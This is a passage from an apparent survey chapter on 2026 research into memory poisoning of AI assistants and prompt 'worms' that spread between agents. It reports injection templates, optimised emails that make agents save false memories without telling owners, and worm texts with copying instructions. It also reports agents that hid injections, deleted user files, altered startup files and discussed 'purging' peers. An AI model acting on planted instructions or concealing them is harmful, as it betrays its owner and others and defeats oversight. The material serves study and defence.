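A planted memory does harm only if the software stores it, a later search returns it and the model acts on it. Earlier demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock showed that this can happen, but not how often. Three studies from 2026 report rates, though some of their best-known figures cover only one of these stages or a favourable set of cases.

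An attack that succeeds 80% of the time at each stage succeeds only about half the time overall:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Multiplying these rates is valid only if each rate is calculated only from the cases that passed the previous stage. The studies define their rates differently, so their percentages often can't be compared directly.

### Getting a document's claim into memory

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three stages for an attacker who controls only material that the user gives to an assistant, such as a document or web page. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a rule about where to upload exported files, but can't see or edit the memory store and takes no part in later conversations.

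The attack wraps any false statement in the same reusable text. The researchers had one language model write this text and a second explain why it had failed on sample documents, so that the first could revise it. They tried the 30 most successful versions on two Claude models and kept the best. They could also reword the false statement to resemble the user's likely requests, which makes a search by meaning more likely to find it.

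The test set had 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to influence conversation, for example through an invented belief or personal detail. In the other 200 it was meant to influence an agent's actions. The researchers tested two ways of managing memory. In one, the assistant's own model decides what to save. In the other, a separate memory manager such as Mem0 watches the conversation and decides. These are the percentages of false memories that the software stored:

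| Who writes the memory, and its aim | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, conversation | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Assistant, actions | 97.0 | 91.5 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Separate manager, conversation | 80.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Separate manager, actions | 61.5 | 46.5 | 5.5 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |

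(An appendix gives 82.2% instead of 96.2% for DeepSeek.)

The paper's headline figure of 99.8% is for GPT-5.5 when it manages its own memory and the false entry is about conversation. The rate is less than half that when a separate manager handles the memory and the entry is about actions. Sonnet 4.6 stored very few entries about actions, but it stored almost two thirds of those about conversation when it managed its own memory.

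A separate manager usually lowers the rate because the attacker's claim has to get into the assistant's reply and the manager then has to select it. Changing only the manager's model changed the overall rate by a factor of 2.6. Other software around the assistant also affects what gets stored. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer entries when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Even in more permissive set-ups, Sonnet 4.6 resisted entries about actions, which suggests that its resistance comes partly from training.

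When Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it often warned the user. It explicitly refused in 42% of such cases for conversation and 61% for actions. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in 2% or fewer and usually answered the question instead. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified the prompt injection in its private reasoning but didn't mention it in its reply, so the user had no reason to distrust the document.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chatbot sites, choosing ones that had already succeeded in their own tests. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The results show that those attacks carry over to real products. Because the attacks were chosen this way, the high success rates don't contradict Sonnet 4.6's much lower rates in the table.

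### Retrieval, use and the end-to-end rate

For the later stages, the researchers placed 400 false memories directly in the store so that they could run a full set of tests even on a model that rarely saved them. Half of the new conversations were about something related to the false memory. A language model selected which memories to retrieve.

For related requests it retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. The use rate, measured with the memory already in the model's context, followed the same pattern:

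| Purpose of the memory | Used, related requests | Used, unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Actions | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The abstract's claim that poisoned memories caused the intended actions in 60% to 89% of successful retrievals therefore applies only to actions and related requests. The introduction describes the same range as a retrieval rate. Across all 1,200 agent tests, including those with unrelated requests, the agents performed or attempted the attacker's action 45.5% of the time.

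Memories designed to leak private data were among the least likely to be stored, but once they were in context, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind, at rates between 44% and 67%. This may be because a false memory that fits the request looks like useful background about the user, which assistants are supposed to take into account.

Pulipaka and colleagues report separate end-to-end rates, which count failures at every stage. For GPT-5.5, with memories about conversation and related requests, the calculation is

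100% × 95.0% × 61.1% ≈ 58%

Every false memory reached the store, but only 58% of attempts changed a later answer. The end-to-end percentages below come from tests in which a language model selected the memories:

| Purpose and later request | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, related | 41.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 73.9 | 69.0 |
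| Conversation, unrelated | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Actions, related | 63.0 | 65.0 | 3.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| Actions, unrelated | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Sonnet 4.6's 3.0% comes from a test of 100 memories, in which it stored only three and then retrieved and used all three. Its use rate in that test was therefore 100%, which would be very misleading on its own. Some models' writing rates behind this table also differ from their earlier ones. For example, GPT-5.4 stored about 80% of the memories about actions here, compared with 97% before.

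The search method can greatly change how often a false memory resurfaces. When the search always returned a fixed number of the closest matches, even if none was relevant, memories about actions came back for at least 98% of unrelated requests. The researchers estimated that up to 27.5% of attacks would then succeed on unrelated requests, with Gemini highest. That estimate is probably too high, because it is based on how often the memory was used in 12 cases where a language model had judged it relevant. When the researchers put every memory in context, which also guarantees retrieval, Gemini's rate was 7%.

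### Probes of the model's internal activity

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether an attack leaves signs in a model's internal activity. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. The best single-layer probes scored 0.93 to 0.99 across six models. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. About 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

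A probe trained on one model did no better than guessing on another. Mathematically aligning the two models' internal activity raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.85. Different models therefore seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways, but a defender would do better to train a separate probe for each model.

The model also gave more attention to successful attacks than to failed ones. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. But in a small test, GPT-OSS-20B attended to the attack text and stored none of the false memories, so attention alone doesn't show that an attack has worked.

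The probe needs access to the model's internals, so an assistant's provider could run it on each incoming document before the model saves anything, but a customer who reaches the model only through a commercial service could not. A score of 0.99 doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, which matters a lot when few documents are poisoned. The attack reuses one template, so new wording would be a harder test.

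### One poisoned observation over many tasks

The benchmark *MemoryDojo* measures what happens over a long series of tasks. It has 155 task sequences in four areas: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of these, 93 stay within one area and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations.

The attacker's text appears once, at the end of something the agent reads through a tool, normally during the first task. It asks for a specific action, such as sending $10 to a certain account. The agent starts each later task with an empty context and whatever its memory system returns. Two of the benchmark's measures are

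Retrieval rate = later tasks in which the poison is among the returned memories / all later tasks

Later-task reach = later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted / all later tasks

A returned memory counts as poisoned even if it contains only a reworded version or a fragment of the text. Reach is the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of those retrievals on which the agent acts. For A-MEM, a system that stores each session as a linked note, the result with GPT-5.6-Luna was

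89.84% × 23.39% ≈ 21.0%

A single observation therefore affected about one later task in five. The retrieval rate already covers every later task, including those in sequences where A-MEM did not store the poison, so also multiplying by the share of sequences where it did (98.92%) would count the storage failures twice.

The next table compares the five memory systems on sequences that stay within one area. The "optimised" columns give results for attack text that a language model refined for each system. All figures are percentages.

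| Memory system | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved | Later-task reach | Retrieved, optimised | Acted on, optimised | Reach, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 |

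### How the design of a memory system affects persistence

With the plain text, Graphiti's reach was little more than a third of A-MEM's. Both stored the poison almost every time, and the agent acted on about 23% of retrievals in each case, so the difference came from retrieval. A-MEM returns notes that can contain much of the original session. Graphiti also keeps the session, but a search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking sequence that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

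Mem0 reduced the risk earlier, when memories are stored. It uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest, and the planted memory entered its store in only 61% of sequences. Memora also extracts facts, but it can return the full sessions they came from. A search that finds only harmless facts can therefore still return the attacker's text.

Letta always keeps some memory in the agent's context, much as OpenClaw does with its identity files. The attack worked at least once in 17% of sequences with Letta, compared with 25% with Graphiti, but the share of affected tasks was about twice as high with Letta. This fits Letta's design, since an instruction that reaches the always-present memory is in context for every later task.

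The results compare complete products, so they don't isolate the effect of any one feature. For instance, A-MEM returned 5 notes per search, while Mem0 returned 20 facts. Reach also depended on the model. With the same optimised text, Letta's reach ranged from 5% with GPT-5.4-mini to 46% with GPT-5.6-Luna, although Graphiti had the lowest reach with each of four models.

When an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may record what the agent did in a new entry that also contains the instruction. With A-MEM and the optimised text, 63% of poisoned retrievals included at least one of these later entries. An owner who deleted only the original entry would therefore often leave the instruction in memory.

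### Optimised text and a fuller memory

A second model produced the optimised text using a description of the memory system and the attacker's goal. It revised the text repeatedly based on results from a separate set of practice tasks. Reach rose for every system, by less than 2 percentage points for Graphiti and by 31 for Letta. Letta's retrieval rate changed only modestly, so most of the increase came from wording that made the agent more likely to act.

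With A-MEM, the optimised text made the agent carry out the attacker's goal immediately in 19% of sequences, compared with 25% for the plain text, but its reach in later tasks was more than double that of the plain text. A test limited to the first session would have missed this increase.

Most of these agents began with an empty memory, unlike an assistant that someone has used for months. To test a fuller memory, the researchers loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, or some 500 messages, before the mixed task sequences. The fair comparison is with the same sequences without that history:

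| Memory system | Retrieved, no history | Retrieved, with history | Reach, no history | Reach, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the poison, but it gave each search many more harmless memories to return instead. Letta's reach fell from the highest to zero. Its permanent section may already have been full of other material, making the attacker's text less likely to get in. Letta's reach also fell, from 46% to 7%, when the poison arrived halfway through a sequence from one area instead of at the start. Mem0's rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

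Reach was lower in the mixed sequences even before the researchers added any history, because many tasks were unrelated to the attacker's goal. A planted banking instruction, for example, is less likely to affect a travel booking. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same difference between related and unrelated requests.

A low rate per task can still mean a high risk over time. With the added history, Memora's reach was only 5.3% of later tasks, but the attack worked at least once in 45% of runs. For an instruction to transfer money, the 45% figure matters more because a single success is enough.

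### One email, and whether the agent mentions it

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored a false memory, its visible replies didn't reveal this, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. They included the second condition because an owner who hears that her agent has saved something odd can delete it.

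In the MemGhost study, the attacker can send only one email. He knows that an agent will read it, but not which model the agent uses or what its owner will ask. MemGhost, a small language model that the researchers trained by trial and error on a simulated agent, writes the email. During training, MemGhost scored well when the simulated agent saved the false memory in a file that loads at every session and didn't mention doing so.

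The test used a real email server on an isolated network, with the malicious email among ordinary ones. In some runs the owner asked the agent to check her inbox. In others the agent checked it on a schedule, and the owner might see no message. The table covers 56 cases that MemGhost had not trained on. Each percentage is a share of all 56, so the columns can't be multiplied.

| Model | Stored, owner asked | Not revealed, owner asked | Full success, owner asked | Full success, scheduled check |
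|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 78.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.3 | 96.4 | 76.8 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4 | 51.8 | 42.9 | 75.0 |

The two Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's software, and GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, so the differences between them aren't due to the models alone. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory almost every time, but its replies usually revealed this because they included reasoning that is hidden in other models. For every model, the attack succeeded more often during scheduled checks.

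Sonnet 4.6 looks much weaker here than in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where it stored only 6.5% of false memories about actions. The studies used different software and different false memories, and MemGhost writes a new email for each memory instead of reusing a template. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

Zhang and colleagues then had the owner ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. Full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, and ranged from 3.6% to 23.2% for the other combinations of agent and model. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the request helps only if the owner reads the report and removes the entry.

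### From test rates to real assistants

No real users took part in these tests. For each false memory, Zhang and colleagues wrote a later request designed to bring it out. They also began with 200 cases and kept the 108 in which a memory placed directly in the store had changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. If none of the discarded cases would have worked, GPT-5.4's 87.5% would correspond to about 47% of the original set:

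0.875 × 108 / 200 ≈ 47%

With Mem0, MemGhost succeeded in 85.7% of scheduled checks on OpenClaw, while the optimised text in *MemoryDojo* affected 21.0% of later tasks. The choice of later requests may also explain much of this gap, because the MemGhost figure is for a request chosen to suit the memory, while the *MemoryDojo* figure covers every task that followed.

Language models judged many of the outcomes. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers and found 97.5% agreement on whether an agent had carried out the attacker's action. Agreement was weaker on whether a memory had influenced a conversation, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The use rate counted any influence the judge detected, and some of it was slight.

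Zhang and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to score MemGhost's emails during training and to judge the final results, so MemGhost may have learned to exploit that model's errors. The risk is greatest for the judgement that a reply reveals nothing, since an owner who knows her own preferences might notice something the judge missed. But a busy owner might overlook a warning that the judge counted as obvious.

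Cruder attacks did much worse against some models. Five types of handwritten email never achieved full success against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, though one reached 78.6% against Grok 4.1 Fast during scheduled checks. The success rates of optimised emails therefore better estimate what a capable attacker could do than what an average malicious email does now. This may change, because a trained model like MemGhost can write each new email in a single pass.

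Real attackers can also try more than once. When Pulipaka and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several versions worked, Sonnet 4.6's end-to-end success rate for actions and related requests rose from 3% to 8%. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the email had already reached the inbox, so their rates don't include messages that a spam filter would stop.

The studies also provide little evidence about how long a planted memory lasts in daily use. The longest sequences in *MemoryDojo* had 60 tasks, with no owner to correct the agent or tidy its memory. In the mixed sequences without added history, reach fell over time for four of the five systems, but Letta's stayed at about 15% even when more than 30 tasks had passed since the poison arrived.

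## Spread from one agent to another, 2024 to 2026

A planted memory can harm people other than the agent's owner if the agent passes it to other agents. A payload is self-propagating if an agent that receives it passes on a copy that has the same effect on the next agent, including making that agent pass it on. The text must therefore carry its own copying instructions, just as Thompson's self-reproducing program contained what it needed to print its own source. Researchers call such text a worm, after the software that spreads between computers, and call an agent that carries it infected.

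### Copying by software and copying by agents

Some applications store every incoming message and later put it back into the model's context, so hostile text keeps circulating whether or not the model accepts it. In other systems, the text spreads only if an agent chooses to save it and send it on, perhaps because it mistakes the text for a legitimate instruction. Two studies from 2024 illustrate these routes.

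Morris II, a worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described in March 2024, targeted an email assistant that automatically saved incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the attacker's email combined text meant to gain priority over other instructions, an instruction to repeat the whole prompt in the output, and a harmful payload. If the assistant later retrieved the email, repeated the prompt in its output and sent that output to someone else, the recipient's assistant also stored the prompt, without its model having to decide to keep it.

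The researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A compromised assistant could add sensitive details from the victim's emails to the messages it wrote. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. This controlled test showed that the attack was feasible, but it did not take place on a public email service.

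In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that repeated the hostile text themselves. One agent read a document and passed its output down a line of others with roles such as summariser or editor. A hostile prompt in the document led each agent to drop its task, do what the attacker wanted and repeat the prompt to the next agent. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, a version of the prompt without the copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. When all agents could read the full history, copying mattered less. For data theft involving more than three agents, the version without the copying instruction then did slightly better.

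Lee and Tiwari also put up to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs and one agent started out infected with hostile text. Each agent had a private memory and retrieved three entries at a time, ranked partly by an importance score from a language model. The hostile text included a request for the top score, which raised GPT-4o's average rating of it from 1.9 to 10 out of 10. With that request, the text reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns. Without it, the infection died out after three turns because memories rated more important displaced the text.

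GPT-3.5 resisted these attacks better than the more capable GPT-4o, often because it failed to carry out the hostile instructions properly. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Combining the labels with special symbols that separated users' text from agents' text stopped every attack in the test, but all the attacks were handwritten. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system and reported that four design changes cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Those rates cover prompt injection in multi-agent systems generally, so they don't measure repeated spread from one agent to another.

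### When spread grows and when it dies out

Suppose an infected agent meets n uninfected agents and converts each with probability p. On average it causes np new cases. The following numbers are illustrative, with n = 5:

p = 0.3: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new cases

p = 0.1: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 new cases

If each infected agent contacts five others and each contact has a 30% chance of passing on the infection, 100 infected agents cause 150 new cases, which cause another 225. At 10%, they cause 50, then 25, and the spread dies out. The spread grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, which with five contacts requires a chance above 20%.

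Chance matters while few agents are infected. Even at p = 0.3, a single infected agent has a 17% chance of infecting none of the five agents it meets (0.7⁵). Later, growth slows because infected agents often meet others that are already infected.

Resistant agents reduce the number of new cases. If a share r of agents can't be infected and agents meet at random, each case causes np(1 − r) others. With np = 1.5, the number of new cases stops growing once r reaches one third. A defence can therefore protect a network without reaching every agent, though unprotected agents can still be infected.

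The formula assumes that p stays the same as the text moves from agent to agent. Agents often reword what they pass on, so a text that at first converts half the agents that receive it may convert hardly any after several agents have reworded it.

### Ideas that spread through a team of coding agents

Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic tested such repeated copying in August 2026. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads through a system of agents because those that adopt it pass it on. The researchers contrast it with Morris II and Prompt Infection, in which they say the system's architecture does the copying. That description fits Morris II better than Prompt Infection, in which Lee and Tiwari's agents repeated the prompt themselves and did not share their memories.

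In one experiment, six agents worked for 30 turns each on a shared coding project. One had a system prompt designed to make it adopt and spread an ideology, and its only ability was to message the others. The other five could also run commands, edit shared files and write to a private MEMORY.md. The ideologies tested were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people.

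The researchers used a simple evolutionary process to develop the infected agent's prompt. A language model, Kimi K2.5, proposed variations, the researchers tested how well each one spread, and the model revised the most successful ones. They typically repeated this for nine generations.

At the end of the experiment, the software warned each agent that it was about to lose its context and gave it one more turn to save what mattered to it. A language model then scored the agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for support of the ideology, and only a 3 counted as infection. This score measures what an agent would carry into its next session but can miss an agent that acts on an idea without recording it. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, did not write the AI welfare ideology to memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability.

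The AI supremacy ideology spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread more widely. In one run, Haiku agents set aside their assigned work to write code for translating whale calls.

The spread of the ideology also depended on the shape of the network. Few agents adopted it when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which was connected to the rest. The prompts had evolved in a network where the infected agent could message everyone, and in this one they usually failed to spread past the connecting agent.

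Some infected Gemini agents changed a startup file so that the AI supremacy message would return, or wrote programs to copy the message into other files. They also discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined. More serious actions were rare, and an agent probed the cloud machine it was running on in only one of 20 trials.

### Chains of agents that lose their context

A worm on a large network would also have to survive between conversations. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that talked for ten turns each. The software then wiped the agents' context and left only their files, including MEMORY.md and an OpenClaw-style SOUL.md. The researchers paired each newly infected agent with agents that had clean files, and repeated this for up to ten handovers.

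An ideology sometimes kept spreading after it lost its meaning. A text about American dominance first linked the agents' existence to American technology, but after several handovers it described their dependence on a particular type of processor and operating system. An AI welfare text lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. An infection rate can therefore stay high after the attacker's goal has disappeared from the text. The evolved texts that kept their meaning did so mainly through a request that each agent copy them word for word.

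The team also evolved texts that asked for a specific action:

- creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency
- altering a coding tool so that it marked the user's files
- deleting files from the user's home directory
- running an installation script from an unknown source

All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second handover, then stayed roughly constant. The share of agents that ran the installation script was lower, because some inspected the script before deciding. A text designed to steal secrets failed to spread on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

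In an artificial test of 20 handovers, the researchers kept only SOUL.md between sessions and compared the surviving versions of the texts. Some versions with copying errors spread better than the originals, for instance after an agent had softened an order or credited the text to a named agent. Attackers might therefore benefit from changes they had not planned.

### Identity files and other workspace files

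An agent that accepted one of the action texts could save it in SOUL.md or another file. The table shows what happened when that agent next interacted with a clean one.

| Where the infected agent held the text | Share of later infected agents | Infected the next agent | Did not pass the text on | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | Not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
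| SOUL.md, saved by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference came from whether the infected agent tried to pass the text on. Agents with the text in SOUL.md tried in 77% of cases, compared with about 32% when it was in another file. When they tried, the success rates were closer, at 71% and 55%. Loading a file into every session therefore helps a worm mainly because the agent sees the copying instruction without looking for it.

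The agents themselves chose where to save the text, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the file's effect. An agent that found the text less convincing may have been less willing to put it in SOUL.md. The rates still help to relate the experiment to the threshold. Averaged over both kinds of file, an infected agent converted the next one about half the time:

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

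At that rate, the infection would keep spreading if each infected agent met more than two susceptible agents. But the test agents had a partner waiting and often nothing else to do, so the rate would probably be lower on a real network.

### Which agents resisted, and the effect of a warning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the action texts completely. Even when the researchers placed one in its SOUL.md, the agent removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so general ability didn't reliably predict resistance.

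Agents with empty SOUL.md files were more susceptible than those with the default OpenClaw file. Coding tasks reduced spread, mostly because infected agents focused on their project files and failed to pass the text on. Agents that were told they were meeting through a social network were more likely to treat messages as suspicious.

A short warning in SOUL.md worked best. It explained that some agents carried ideas designed to spread, and told the agent to refuse any request to both perform an action and pass the request on. With the warning in place, none of the action texts spread, and some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to clean their files.

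The researchers then tried to evolve texts that would overcome the warning on Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none spread past the first agent it infected. One advertising text, which described copying more subtly, converted that first agent about 5% of the time.

The warning worked well partly because it named the open request for copying that all these texts contained. Without that request, agents stopped passing the texts on. A text that made an agent ignore its system prompt, or that spread without an explicit request, might avoid the defence. Legitimate work also includes requests to do something and tell others, such as adopting a new coding standard and informing the rest of the team. Before using the warning everywhere, a company would need to check how often warned agents refused such requests.

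### Worms on OpenClaw

OpenClaw agents have more tools and more ways to exchange material than the agents in *Mind Viruses*. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network and tested a worm that spread through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message. An attack counted as successful only if the target saved the worm's text in AGENTS.md, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the text on. The worm could make up to three attempts on each target. The table gives success rates in per cent from 2,250 trials.

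| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |

Skills were the most reliable attack route against every model except Minimax-M2.5. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and direct messages but accepted nine out of ten malicious skills. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the overall success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

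Some agents spread the worm without carrying out its payload. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the payload in 48% of trials but passed the worm's text on in 55%. An owner who checked only for harmful commands would miss these agents, because the attack had done nothing visible on their machines.

The researchers also followed chains of up to five handovers. Chains that used skills lasted 4.8 handovers on average, compared with 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. A skill or web page stays the same when agents share it, while a direct message passes through the model each time and becomes vaguer. The ideologies in *Mind Viruses* weakened in a similar way.

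Zhang, Wei and colleagues project that such a worm could reach most of a network of 40,000 agents within about eight rounds if all of them used Minimax-M2.5. They assume that each agent contacts five others per round, so each infected agent initially infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per round. Even if owners clean half the infected agents every round, the projected share of infected agents settles at 37% to 58%, depending on the language model the agents use.

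The success rates come from experiments, but the figure of five contacts is an assumption. The projection also assumes that agents mix evenly and all use the same language model, whereas many real assistants may rarely talk to a stranger's agent. A marketplace could remove the malicious skill that the worm relied on. The projection is therefore better read as a worked example of the threshold than as a forecast.

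The vulnerability extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm infected Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, at comparable rates. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports another worm that moved between agent frameworks through stored files without human action.

### A search for spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 1.4 million posts collected up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, searched for suspicious phrases, and then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify posts in which accounts tried to spread something like a mind virus. They found about 2,000 such posts from about 400 accounts.

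They then looked for later posts that repeated the same links, names or wording. Most groups of matching posts came from one account or a few. In the clearest case, posts asked agents to write in a particular forum, copy the invitation into all their future posts and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted on matching schedules produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the request, but activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped posting, and the researchers found no sign that those agents had spread the request to others.

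An invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory, so the religion did not depend on the agent copying text faithfully. But other agents made fewer than ten posts with the installation instructions, and people who had heard about the religion elsewhere may have directed some of those posts.

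The search would have missed wording that avoided the chosen phrases and could not cover private messages. A test on a local copy of Moltbook supports the view that spread there is difficult. Evolved posts sometimes infected one agent, but that agent's own posts mixed the text with other topics and never infected another. Spread was more successful when the post led an agent to run a script that rewrote its SOUL.md. This worked about 60% of the time over a single handover on Gemini 3 Flash, but the researchers did not test a longer chain.

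### The viral persona

Many of the evolved texts had a similar style, even when they carried different ideas. They described agents as nodes or carriers of memory, and mentioned resonance, protocols, survival between sessions and an approaching unity. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona". It is looser than the persona in an identity file because it has no fixed name or rules.

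The style might have become common because it helped texts spread, or because the language model that produced them tends to write that way. The researchers compared evolved texts with new ones that had gone through no selection. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of evolved texts and 96% of new ones, while resonance appeared in 22% of evolved texts and 29% of new ones. The model's tendencies therefore explain much of the pattern. Nearly all the other models they tried produced similar themes.

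Removing the style reduced spread in some tests, particularly for harmful ideologies, possibly because the style makes a harmful idea more acceptable. Other texts spread well without it, and one about American dominance spread better after the change. Results were mixed for texts that requested actions.

In another experiment, the researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished texts in this style from plain versions. When they strengthened this pattern in Gemma and Qwen models, the models contacted other agents more often. However, the plain versions may also have contained weaker appeals to spread, so the pattern could represent the strength of those appeals instead of the style.

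### Personas that users copied between chats

People had reported something similar among chatbot users a year earlier. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described what she called Spiral Personas, chatbot characters that wrote about spirals, consciousness and recursion and claimed to have awakened. She found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a sharp increase that April, mostly involving ChatGPT 4o.

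Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce such a character in a new chat. They also made "spores", collections of text that defined a particular character so that it could continue elsewhere, sometimes on another company's model. A spore works somewhat like an identity file, except that a person has to move it from one chat to the next. Some users attributed the increase to ChatGPT's memory of past chats, but Lopez noted that it seemed to begin before OpenAI released that feature on 10 April.

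Her evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. She searched hundreds or more Reddit accounts for cases that fitted a pattern, which can't show how common the pattern was. She found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear what a user had asked for. She also informally tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, without comparison prompts, and judged that about half produced the right kind of character.

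It is also hard to separate the role of people from that of the text. Lopez argued that most of the personas were parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs. A commenter on her post suggested instead that users might be trying to help what they believed were fellow sentient beings. The later essay *Persona Parasitology* called the language of parasitism "fairly descriptive" so far and asked what predictions would follow from it.

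A shared vocabulary also doesn't establish that a persona moved from one chat to another. In *Mind Viruses*, different models that had not received an earlier copy produced much the same themes when asked to write text that would spread. Stronger evidence would come from tracing a particular seed through complete transcripts and comparing it with an ordinary prompt given to similar users.

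## Threat models and defences for assistants with persistent state

An owner can try to stop a planted instruction when her agent saves it, when a search returns it, or when the agent acts on it. Where she should concentrate depends on her threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and what needs protecting. The earlier invoice example shows how these defences differ. A stranger's email led an agent to save a directive in USER.md, and a week later the agent followed it and sent a genuine invoice to the attacker.

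### What the main threat models cover

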